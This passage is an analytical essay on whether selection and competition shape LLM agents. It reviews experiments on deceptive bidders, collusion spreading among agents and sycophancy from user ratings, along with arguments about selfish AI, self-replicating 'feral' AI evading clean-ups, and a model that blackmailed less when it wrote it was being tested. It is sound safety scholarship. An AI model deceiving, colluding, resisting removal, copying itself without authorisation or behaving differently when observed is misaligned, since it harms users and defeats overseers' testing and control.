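In an earlier experiment, agents had much more influence over one another's results. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play the Donor Game, in which each player starts with 10 units. In each round, the agents form pairs, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, who receives double that amount. If a donor with 10 units gives 5 to a partner who also has 10, the donor is left with 5 and the partner has 20. Their combined total rises from 20 to 25, but the donor now has less than the partner.

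After 12 rounds, the richest six agents survived. Six newcomers read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and then the game restarted. This continued for ten generations in all. No two agents met twice, so only a third party could repay a gift. Donors saw how the recipient had recently treated others, which made such repayment possible.

The theory behind the game has a formula much like Hamilton's rule. Let $c$ be the cost of helping, $b$ the benefit to the recipient, and $q$ the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record. A policy of helping only those with a good record can hold out against free riders when

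$$qb > c.$$

Here $b$ is twice $c$, so donors need to know the recipient's record more than half the time. But when everybody is generous, agents that give to anyone do just as well as agents that check the record first. If the indiscriminate givers take over, free riders can exploit them. More stable policies distinguish a donor who refused to help a miser from one who was merely stingy, which requires knowing how the recipient's past partners behaved.

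Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations. Their strategies added increasingly complex ways to punish free riders, some of which used information about past partners. These agents did even better when they could give up some of their own resources to punish others. Groups running on Gemini 1.5 Flash became only slightly more cooperative, if at all, while GPT-4o groups became less trusting. Results also varied between runs of the same model.

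The survival rules were identical for all three models, so they cannot explain why one group became more generous and another less. The models' earlier training must account for much of the difference. The Claude result also shows that agents can become more cooperative even when their survival depends on finishing ahead of others.

It is less clear that selection caused the change. Vallinder and Hughes told the agents to maximise their own resources and that the best half would survive, so a newcomer could work out a better strategy regardless of which agents had survived. They did not run an equivalent of the neutral condition, in which survivors are picked at random. As Pilgrim and colleagues point out, Vallinder and Hughes acknowledged that the way newcomers write strategies might have caused the trend.

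### One bidder rewrites its instructions

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that did not reproduce. They wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a contract. Each agent had a private profile with its true costs, skills and timetable. GPT-4o played the client and saw only what the bidders wrote. A separate GPT-4o auditor compared the bidders' statements with their profiles and counted the falsehoods.

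One bidder rewrote its own instructions once, after learning whether it had won a bidding session and reflecting on the result. When the instructions did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6 to 48 per cent after the rewrite, and the share of its turns that contained a falsehood rose from 64 to 78 per cent. Grok-4's win rate rose from 10 to 40 per cent, and its share of deceptive turns from 36 to 48 per cent. Both measures also rose for the other four models. But all six had lied in at least 84 per cent of sessions before the rewrite, so it increased deception that was already common.

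This is individual adaptation, like an animal learning a trick. Agents that lost a contract remained, winners were not copied, and each agent kept the instructions it had rewritten. Ying and colleagues nevertheless call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". Maynard Smith and Price used that term for a strategy that mutants can't displace once most of a population follows it, and one revision by one bidder can't establish that.

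The scenarios also favoured lying. In the example Ying and colleagues publish, one bidder cannot meet the deadline and the other cannot meet the budget, so any honest bid has a visible fault. The client had no way to check claims, and a liar faced no penalty later. The rise in win rates is also hard to interpret. The figures from before the rewrite are identical to those for one-shot bids, where the two bidders' win rates added up to at most 16 per cent, even though the client was instructed to name a winner.

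In a smaller set of ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues advised some bidders not to lie and encouraged others to deceive. When advised to be honest, Gemini-2.5-Pro won every contract, and only about 40 per cent of its turns contained falsehoods. But the honesty-guided Gemini and Kimi-K2 bidders made more than five separate false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for bidders without guidance. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that honest bidders need more intense rhetoric. They define the measure as a count of deceptive claims, however, so these bidders seem to have told more lies in fewer turns.

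The deceptive strategies transferred to new scenarios. After adapting in one scenario, the Gemini and Qwen bidders that had been encouraged to deceive won every contract in nine others, while the Qwen bidders advised to be honest won 67 per cent. In each new scenario, the bidders again competed before a client that couldn't check the facts, so the result suggests that the strategy is widely useful but provides little evidence about whether the bidders had acquired a drive to deceive.

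### Training for applause

A model can also adapt to an audience through ordinary training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had a model write two drafts of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a social media post. GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated people, each with a short biography, who chose between the drafts. El and Zou then trained the model only on the draft that most of the simulated people preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's written comments.

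They did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table shows results from the second version of the training. A gain of 5 points means the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's in 55 per cent of comparisons.

| Task and model | Gain in audience preference | Misleading messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|
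| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, despite instructions to stay truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another raised the death toll in a news story from 78 to 80. The largest increase, which El and Zou report as 188.6 per cent, amounts to about 31 extra misleading posts in every thousand. Their abstract also pairs some gains with harms from a different model. For example, it lists Llama's 4.9-point gain in votes alongside Qwen's 22.3 per cent rise in election disinformation.

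The gain in persuasiveness seems to be real, since human participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. The harms were less consistent. When El and Zou repeated the training with simulated people described only by facts such as age and income, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric increased again, but on average election disinformation stayed the same and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

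El and Zou attribute the harms to market competition, but the competitors in training were two drafts by the same model. The rejected draft was discarded, and the model that wrote it continued training. This is a single training run in which the score comes from a comparison, similar to DeepSeek's method of scoring each answer against the model's other answers to the same question. An audience whose only information comes from the message can prefer an invented detail to a vague but true statement, whether it compares two drafts or rates one draft out of ten.

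El and Zou also didn't train a model on randomly chosen drafts, the equivalent of the neutral condition in the arithmetic market. Without that comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of the audience's preferences from the effect of training a model on its own writing. The comparison would help explain the results for Qwen's sales pitches, which won almost no extra customers but became about 40 per cent more likely to misrepresent the product.

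### Rule-breaking that spreads by example

Behaviour can spread among agents even if nobody retrains, removes or copies them. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave agents a record of earlier decisions and results, and studied how this record influenced their later choices.

One experiment involved no other agents. A model solving maths problems could pay 0.7 units to use a coding tool or 0.2 units to reason without it. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth the extra 0.5 units if it raised the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 points on an easy one. A version of Qwen trained to use the tool apparently applied a lesson from easy problems to hard ones. As its record filled with easy problems, the share of hard problems on which it used the tool fell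 from 57 to 17 per cent, and its accuracy on hard problems fell from 59 to 45 per cent.

In another experiment, eight agents decided whether to collude. If enough of them did, each colluder's capital grew by a fifth. If too few did, the colluders lost a fifth, while the others' capital stayed the same. After each round, every agent saw the others' choices and the outcome. Before the game, Han and colleagues had trained some versions of the model not to collude. When success required four colluders, the more effective training cut the initial rate of collusion from 77 to 36 per cent.

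Over three rounds, collusion spread when it needed at least two or four agents to succeed, even among the trained models. In one game that required four, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third. When collusion required six or eight agents, early failures reduced it, often almost to zero. Unlike aggression in the Hawk-Dove game, collusion becomes safer as more agents join, so groups tend towards full collusion or none.

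These colluders come closest to a coalition in this set of experiments, but under the payoff rule their collusion took nothing from the agents that stayed out. No agent could choose its partners, exclude anyone or change sides for a better offer. Han and colleagues describe the spread of collusion as imitation, but a colluder that had just gained a fifth could also have repeated a choice that had worked, without copying anyone. Showing some agents only their own results would have distinguished between these explanations.

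They also had agents bargain in two groups, one trying to raise a number and the other trying to lower it. Over six rounds, more and more untrained agents proposed values that went against their own side, especially when one side heavily outnumbered the other. Agents trained to keep to their roles rarely did this, even in later rounds. This result is more encouraging than the general claim in *Alignment Tipping Process* that current training offers little protection.

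### Selecting for high test scores

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) uses a purely numerical simulation to show how far selection can go wrong without any contest between agents. Each "model" is a set of numbers representing several "beliefs". Every belief has two values, one for how well it scores on an alignment test and one for how much good it does in the world. Models with higher test scores leave more copies, and the good or harm they do does not affect their survival.

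Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm, so the word implies no intention to mislead. In the simplest version, if the two values have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}.$$

When test scores are uncorrelated with value, a quarter of beliefs are harmful but score well. This share falls to a sixth when $\rho = 0.5$ and to zero when the test measures value perfectly. In the simulations with no correlation, selection raised the share to about 35 per cent, because half of the high-scoring beliefs are harmful and selection removes low scorers without distinguishing beneficial beliefs from harmful ones among the rest.

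In a later version, Eicher drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied a tenth of the beliefs, 32 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive. Comparing these figures overstates the increase. Some beliefs from the neutral cluster also scored well and did harm, so more than a tenth of the beliefs were deceptive from the start.

The proposed remedies worked best together. Steadily improving how well the test detected real value reduced deceptive beliefs but also lowered the models' test scores. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' true value when done on its own. Combining both measures with random mutation reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by about 9 percentage points and raised true value, with almost no loss in test scores. Eicher tested each measure alone and all three together, but no pairs,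 so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. The simulation shows the consequences of a flawed test but provides no evidence about how flawed real alignment tests are.

### Rivalry or a badly chosen score?

Set side by side, the experiments cover very different kinds of adaptation.

| Experiment | What varies | What carries over | Can agents affect one another's results? |
|---|---|---|---|
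| Pilgrim and colleagues | system prompts | altered copies of profitable prompts | only through who gets copied |
| Vallinder and Hughes | written strategies | survivors, whose strategies newcomers read | yes, by giving or refusing |
| Ying and colleagues | one bidder's instructions | that bidder's own revision | yes, since the client picks one |
| El and Zou | drafts by one model | parameters trained on the preferred draft | no, but drafts compete for approval |
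| Han and colleagues | actions | a record of past results | not in maths, but yes in collusion and bargaining |
| Eicher | sets of beliefs | copies of high-scoring sets | only through who gets copied |

Gifts and collusion require other agents, so the changes in the Donor Game and the collusion game could not have happened to an agent on its own. Neither game showed agents wanting rank or power over others. The Claude agents in the Donor Game became more generous, and the agents that colluded in the other game did so when they expected others to collude too.

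A badly chosen score could produce the other results even without competition. If a buyer of arithmetic charges for words and never checks the answers, the buyer will get short, wrong answers, and a single training run with the same scoring rule would probably produce them too. Pilgrim and colleagues distinguish their result from reward hacking because their agents never saw a reward, but the answers would be just as bad for the buyer either way.

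Competition might still make deception worse. Suppose a lone bidder needs a mark of 7 out of 10 from the client. An honest bid gets 5 and a bid with a false deadline gets 8, so the bidder learns to lie but has no reason to exaggerate further. If a rival's false bid also gets 8, the bidder needs a 9, and the rival may then try for a 10. None of these experiments could detect such an escalation, because none compared bidders who face a fixed standard with bidders who face each other, while letting both sides adapt.

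Telling agents that they are competing also makes the results harder to interpret. Vallinder and Hughes told their agents who would survive, and Ying and colleagues told theirs to beat the other bidder. Language models are trained on many descriptions of how people behave in contests, so such instructions could prompt ruthless or cunning behaviour before any adaptation. Pilgrim and colleagues avoided this by hiding the market from their agents, but those agents had no opportunity for social behaviour. A market with hidden incentives in which agents could also bargain or mislead each other would be a better test of whether selection favours those traits.

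Han and colleagues tested whether agents would keep skipping the coding tool on hard problems, where skipping it no longer helped, but nobody ran a similar test on deception. Ying and colleagues could have paired the agents that lied successfully with a client who had access to the private profiles, or given them a task with no rival and no contract to win. If an agent kept inventing deadlines in those settings and lost work because of it, that would be evidence of something more lasting than a strategy.

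## Whether the market for deployed models acts as natural selection

In those experiments, the researchers chose the payments and decided who would be replaced. In the real market for AI systems, millions of people and firms choose between models, and developers use those choices to decide what to build next. The choices also determine which deployed models spread and which are withdrawn. This market selection could give AI the competitive history that Zador and LeCun said it lacked, because even a model trained without rivals would come from a line of products that had outsold others.

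### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI systems of the future will probably be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

Hendrycks supports the first premise with Lewontin's three conditions. He argues that AI systems will vary because an army, a company and a household want different things from them. They will also inherit traits, because developers modify old versions or imitate successful ones. He calls this condition retention and says it doesn't require reproduction. Even a model trained from scratch reuses the network design, data and training environments that worked for earlier models. In biological theory, *A niche construction-based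 approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* supports this view, using simulations to argue that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce.

The remaining condition is that some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks illustrates it with web browsers. Microsoft stopped users from removing Internet Explorer, but people left as more websites failed to work in it. Microsoft now promotes Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome, so the design of the browser that beat Internet Explorer has spread into Microsoft's own products.

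The second premise concerns which traits would spread. Usefulness is one, but Hendrycks points out that only appearing useful also wins customers. An AI that is built into a company's daily operations is harder to switch off, so over time the systems still running will tend to be the ones that are hard to remove. Agents with weak rules also have more options than agents with strict ones. Suppose a company's agent can gain 10 by breaking a regulation, at the risk of a fine of 50. Breaking it is profitable on average if the chance of getting caught is below 20 per cent. A company that compared its agents only by profit would then keep the agent told "don't get caught" and drop the one told to obey the law.

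Hendrycks uses "selfish" for any behaviour that helps an AI spread at the expense of others, whatever its motives. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no idea what a human is. Selfish AI certainly exists by this standard, but looms that put people out of work were selfish too. The broad definition makes the premise easier to accept but weakens the conclusion, because a system can be selfish in this sense without anything like a drive for power. Hendrycks also expects power-seeking and deception, which need separate evidence.

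Hendrycks's historical evidence is that AI has become harder to understand as it has become more capable. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read. AlphaZero taught itself to play, and language models later picked up dangerous knowledge that their developers had not meant to teach them. Hendrycks blames competition for this loss of control, but a single developer with no rivals might also have switched to learning systems because they worked better.

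### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of natural selection in the middle of his argument. He shows that it applies to AI in a minimal sense that also covers dog breeding, then predicts that AI will show the results of blind selection, in which no intelligent agent decides what survives.

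Their alternative draws on a later book by Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as a matter of degree. Processes differ in how faithfully they copy, how smoothly small changes affect success, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Animals in the wild are a standard case. Empires are a marginal case because some grow at the expense of others, but they do not clearly reproduce. Most computer viruses are also marginal because their copies never vary.

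By these measures, AI development is some way from the standard case of natural selection. Engineers replace whole designs at once, and companies borrow from competitors. Boudry and Friederich consider it most important that people with some foresight choose both which changes to try and which results to keep. They compare this to domestication, by which they mean human control of reproduction. Breeders produced gentle dogs by preventing aggressive ones from breeding, and developers can likewise discard models that deceive people. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, because the result depends on the breeders. People also bred fighting dogs, and an army may want a lethal machine.

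Humans may control selection among AI systems without controlling the variation they select from. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a future in which AI systems design their own successors. Humans in the model own the computers, so they decide which of the proposed programs to run, but they cannot decide what the programs propose. They can reject every proposal, but then they have no new program to run.

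Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that understands what its breeders want and hides its real aims from them. They reply that such an AI must already be selfish, so the argument risks being circular. A Darwinian version, they say, would need selfishness to grow gradually over many generations without the designers noticing and acting against it.

The charge of circularity is weaker than it looks, because in biology too, a trait has to arise in some other way, usually by mutation, before selection can spread it. Earlier examples showed that a single training run can produce deceptive behaviour by imitation or by rewarding a trick that fools the grader. The market would then only have to not filter that behaviour out. But Boudry and Friederich are right that a hidden trait spreads only if it helps the models that have it, and a motive that a model never acts on wouldn't help.

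### What one model passes to the next

When a chatbot gains users, its developer runs more copies of it. This growth resembles that of bacteria, except that the copies are identical and none mutates into a successor. A popular model affects later models only through the developers who build them. Its success brings in money for more training and data about what users like, and it gives competitors something to imitate.

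If developers start from an old model's parameters and train them further, the new model inherits nearly everything, including faults nobody has found. If they start with new parameters, they may still reuse code, documents and people's ratings of earlier answers. They can also use distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained several small models from Alibaba and Meta on answers produced with its own R1 model, so those models inherited from another company's model.

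These routes pass on some traits better than others. Code and network design affect what a model can learn, but have little influence on how it will treat people. Ratings and sample answers have much more. If the people who rated an old model preferred flattery, a new model trained on the same ratings will learn to flatter even if it shares no parameters with the old one. A motive that rarely shows in a model's answers is harder to pass on this way. So there is heredity between model generations, but its strength depends on the trait and on what the developers choose to keep.

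Boudry and Friederich think that borrowing between companies weakens natural selection because it mixes the lines of descent. It does blur competition between lineages, since a company's methods can survive in a rival's model even if the company loses the market. But borrowing may also spread useful traits faster, because rivals can copy a popular way of pleasing users before any company drives out the others. Bacteria also transfer genes directly to one another, and antibiotic resistance often spreads between species this way.

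### What users rewarded in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

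Users' approval therefore entered the reward function, which had seemed to be the part of training most under engineers' control. A company added a signal whose content came from a large number of users, so this did not require reward functions to evolve as they did in Capture the Flag.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, some as if they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers and announced that it was making GPT-5 warmer. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite renewed protests. People's attachment thus kept the model in service for a while, much as Hendrycks had predicted, and GPT-5 took on some of its manner.

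The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematics of selection, can separate what users did from what developers did. Let $z$ measure a trait, such as the share of a model's answers that flatter, and let $w$ be how much the model's use grows. If $\Delta z$ is the difference between a model and its replacement, the average level of the trait changes by

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}},$$

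where bars and $\mathrm{E}$ stand for averages. The covariance term gives the effect of users moving between models, and the other term gives the effect of developers changing them.

Suppose two models have equal numbers of users. The first flatters in 20 per cent of its answers and the second in 60 per cent, so the average is 40 per cent. Users then move towards the second model until it has 60 per cent of them. This market shift alone raises the average by 4 points, to 44 per cent. If the second model's developer then replaces it with a retrained version that flatters in only 30 per cent of answers, and the first model stays the same, the average falls by 18 points, to 26 per cent.

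If the developer had instead trained the replacement on its users' ratings, both terms could have been positive. OpenAI did something like this in April 2025, then reversed it. The episode supports Hendrycks on what users can reward, and Boudry and Friederich on how quickly a developer can intervene. It also suggests how user rewards and developer intervention can conflict, since OpenAI removed excessive flattery in the spring and responded to complaints about too little warmth in the summer.

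GPT-4o is much weaker evidence that markets favour power-seeking. Its users rewarded pleasant conversation, and nothing in the episode required the model to want to survive or acquire anything. If users came to prefer bluntness, a flattering model would lose customers unless its developer changed it. For power-seeking to spread, buyers would have to prefer agents that take more access or resources than their tasks need, or at least not notice the excess. Someone who uses a chatbot for companionship has little reason to reward such behaviour, but a firm that judges a purchasing agent only by its profits might reward it by accident.

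*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues (2025), lists selection pressures as one of seven sources of risk when many AI systems interact. It distinguishes undesirable dispositions produced by competition from those learned from human data. The market makes the two hard to tell apart. A model may flatter because it learned from people who flatter, because raters rewarded flattery, or because a less flattering model lost its customers. A developer who wants to reduce flattery needs to know how much each cause contributes.

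### Many breeders at once

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the argument over domestication in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. According to the abstract, which The Living Library reprints, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. They warn that selfish copying in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Ray's Tierra is an example.

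Their position is more cautious than Hendrycks's. According to a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three expect that agentic AI, which acts over many steps with little supervision, "may soon" meet all the criteria for genuine Darwinian evolution. They place the Darwin Gödel Machine close to that threshold. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a long reply that he later condensed for PNAS, that humans still set the tests the machine's agents have to pass.

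Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that domestication assumes central control. Anyone can copy and alter an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and users, hobbyists and competitors all help decide which versions spread. The three researchers think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that domestication was rarely centralised, since thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops through separate and often unconscious choices. He argues that if breeders want different things, their animals should become more varied, and one dominant, selfish type becomes less likely.

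This argument is persuasive where buyers' tastes differ. Some people want a blunt assistant and others a gentle one, and their choices need not push the whole market in either direction. But buyers with different needs can still favour the same trait without meaning to. Suppose ten companies use AI for ten unrelated jobs, and each finds it troublesome to replace a system that has learned its files and procedures. All ten will keep such systems longer than ones that are easier to replace, although none of them wanted a system that was hard to remove. Hendrycks's prediction about self-preservation requires only that buyers' choices overlap in this way.

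Selection later in a model's life can also undo earlier selection. Müller and his co-authors argue that a developer may select for docility, but a platform may then choose the versions that hold users' attention or get past filters. Criminals may select for skill at attack. Boudry compares this to tobacco companies making cigarettes as addictive as possible. He attributes the harm to people pursuing profit and sees no need to call the product selfish.

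He is right that talk of selfish products adds little when a seller's aims already explain a trait. Boudry and Friederich make the same point about cocker spaniels, whose genes one could describe as using floppy ears to manipulate people. Such a description is more useful when a trait spreads that no seller or buyer wanted. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, buyers who charged for words ended up with wrong answers. Human control over reproduction didn't prevent that, because the buyers' criterion left out something they needed.

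### Selecting for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with livestock fails for another reason. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait helped the cows or the maize escape human control. Developers select AI systems for intelligence, and humans have kept control of other species largely because they were more intelligent. Selecting for intelligence could therefore weaken developers' control over AI systems.

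Boudry again points to chess computers, which have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But chess computers can't reason about their operators, so they are weak evidence about systems that can. As that ability grows, control may or may not get harder, depending on whether the two are correlated, as length and accuracy are in the arithmetic market.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that evaluation of increasingly complex systems will be "phenotypic", meaning that testers will judge a system by its behaviour because they cannot fully understand its workings. They may therefore miss failures that are rare but catastrophic. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no disaster. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks,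 they can expect about a thousand disasters.

Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but says it was also true of every breeder until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. His paper with Friederich is less reassuring than his reply, because it mentions that breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous. A poisonous potato harms the people who eat that crop, but developers can put the same faulty model into millions of conversations in a day. A model's faults may also be harder to detect by testing than a potato's, since Claude resorted to blackmail much less often in runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

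Boudry nevertheless thinks selection is improving how models behave. Companies retrain models that behave deceptively, and he cites the analyst Will Rinehart's argument that newer models score better on alignment tests partly because companies compete to release them. An earlier essay, Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, describes companies rushing to correct chatbots that encourage suicide or tell people to leave their spouses. These are good reasons to expect fewer visible failures, but they are weaker evidence about hidden ones, since in Eicher's simulation selection raised scores on a flawed test while the share of harmful but high-scoring beliefs also grew.

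### When the breeders compete

Market selection acts on AI developers as well as their models, because a developer can lose customers to a rival whose model is less restricted. Dog breeders, by contrast, seldom go bankrupt because their dogs are too gentle. *AI and Evolution* also describes selection among businesses that use AI, in which those that hand more work to AI outperform those that hold back. This can increase the power of AI systems without changing their motives. For example, if cautious firms fail and the survivors let AI manage their bank accounts, people have given AI more influence.

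Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between firms can also improve safety. Airlines compete on their safety records, and flying has become much safer. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition to build cheap reactors would erode standards.

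They admit that AI is harder to regulate because people use it for so many things and understand so little of how it works. AI also differs in who suffers when something goes wrong. A plane crash harms the airline's own customers, but a company that buys an agent to deal with suppliers may profit when the agent misleads them, and the suppliers had no say in the purchase. In the earlier example, the agent that broke regulations was the better buy as long as it was caught less than a fifth of the time. Better detection or larger fines would change that, and aviation had plenty of both.

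Two events from 2026 show developers' standards for selecting models moving in opposite directions. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do in internal tests. This is the clearest recent case of selection against something close to power-seeking. By withholding a new flagship model, OpenAI kept the model's fault from spreading through the market.

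OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is still only partial support for the domestication argument. Customers never had the chance to reject the model, so the decision reflects one company's judgement rather than the market's preferences. Shelving a release also doesn't end the model's lineage, because OpenAI could reuse its parameters, data or training methods in a successor, which might inherit the fault. And developers can shelve a model only for behaviour that their tests reveal.

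In February, by contrast, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

That condition makes Anthropic's caution depend on what its rivals do, so the payoff of caution is frequency-dependent, like the payoff of aggression in the Hawk-Dove game. A company loses little by pausing when its rivals also pause, but if it pauses alone, it may lose its customers and with them its influence over how AI develops. Managers can foresee this loss and relax their standards in advance, so selection between firms can weaken caution without eliminating any firm.

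The change concerns when Anthropic would stop development, and does not show that it began to choose less honest models. A company racing to release a model can still retrain it whenever it catches the model lying, but haste leaves less time to catch it. For now, competition between firms seems more likely to weaken the tests models must pass than to directly reward models for seeking power.

### Copies that nobody controls

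Breeding ends if AI systems begin to copy themselves without human permission. Boudry and Friederich call such systems feral, and they agree with Hendrycks that feral systems competing for computing time and money could evolve dangerous drives. They don't expect every loss of control to lead to this kind of evolution, because intelligent machines might plan their own evolution, and a superintelligent one would have little reason to rely on blind trial and error.

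Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that attempts to stop a feral population could make it harder to stop, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose 1,000 copies of a program are loose on the internet, and ten of them have a variation that hides them from detection. A clean-up deletes 99 per cent of the other 990, leaving about ten, so half of the survivors can hide. If the population grows back to 1,000 in the same proportions, an identical clean-up leaves about 500 hidden copies and five ordinary ones. Two rounds have raised the share that can hide from 1 per cent to about 99, which would not have happened if the first clean-up had deleted every copy.

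Boudry accepts this reasoning and thinks that feral AI will probably appear at some point, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a true catastrophe, and he wants well-behaved AI systems to hunt the feral ones. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. One of his readers pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because humans bred their ancestors. Feral AI might likewise keep much of its trained behavior at first, but for how long would depend on whether docility put it at a disadvantage in the competition for computers.

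The two sides disagree mostly about how near this is. In their rejoinder, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instruction, and others in which systems made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. Evolution also needs variation, because selection cannot act on a population of identical copies. A system that could also rewrite its own code or instructions would provide that variation.

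They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the harm of doing without a technology, and he blames it for avoidable deaths from air pollution where governments rejected nuclear power. Neither argument is evidence of how likely feral AI is. Both sides still support the most direct measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

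A ban requires a way to identify what it covers. A week after the rejoinder, Rana and Singh (2026) argued in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that examines the whole system around a model. A model with fixed parameters might pass every test of its character and still run inside a program that copies it, changes its instructions and keeps the versions that earn the most.

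## Whether copies of one model cooperate like close relatives

A single training run can supply thousands of agents that share every parameter, and ordinary deployment already runs many copies of a model at once. Animals often help close relatives at their own expense. Hendrycks argues that, similarly, AI systems will have far more kinship with one another than with people, so kin selection will tend to make them "nepotistic toward one another".

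### Why shared parameters are not enough

*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes an agent, such as an animal, from the replicators it carries, such as its genes. Kin selection can favour an animal that helps its sister even when this puts it at a disadvantage, because some of the sister's offspring inherit the gene for helping.

Deployed copies usually lack that inheritance. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model are running and one gives up its task so that ten others can finish theirs. Afterwards there are still 1,000 copies with the same parameters, each as likely to help as before. Relatedness also has little meaning in such a group, because it measures how similar a pair is relative to the rest of the population, and here every pair is equally similar.

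Selection can still favour helping if helping affects which model the developer trains or deploys next. Suppose copies of one model ignore each other and finish 60 per cent of their tasks, while copies of another help each other and finish 70 per cent. A developer who keeps the better team also keeps the parameters that led to helping. Similarly, selection between whole colonies favoured helpful signals among Floreano and colleagues' robots.

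Reinforcement learning can also favour helping between copies, but only with the right scoring. Suppose four copies usually score 0.5 each. One stops to help, so its own score falls to 0.2 while the others' scores rise to 0.7, raising the total from 2.0 to 2.3. If training compares each copy with the group's average of 0.575, the helper gets a credit of −0.375 and the others get 0.125 each. Training then discourages helping and strengthens whatever the other three did. Among animals, a sister who receives help can spread the gene for helping even if she never helped, whereas a training step mainly strengthens the behaviour that earned the score. Training on the team's total would encourage helping, because 2.3 is higher than the usual 2.0.

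Designers can also build kinship into the reward. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives agents artificial genes. Each agent's reward also includes the other agent's reward, weighted by how similar their genes are. If the similarity is three quarters, an agent that gives up 1 unit of reward to help another gains overall when the other receives more than 4/3. This reproduces Hamilton's rule because the designers put the similarity weighting into the reward.

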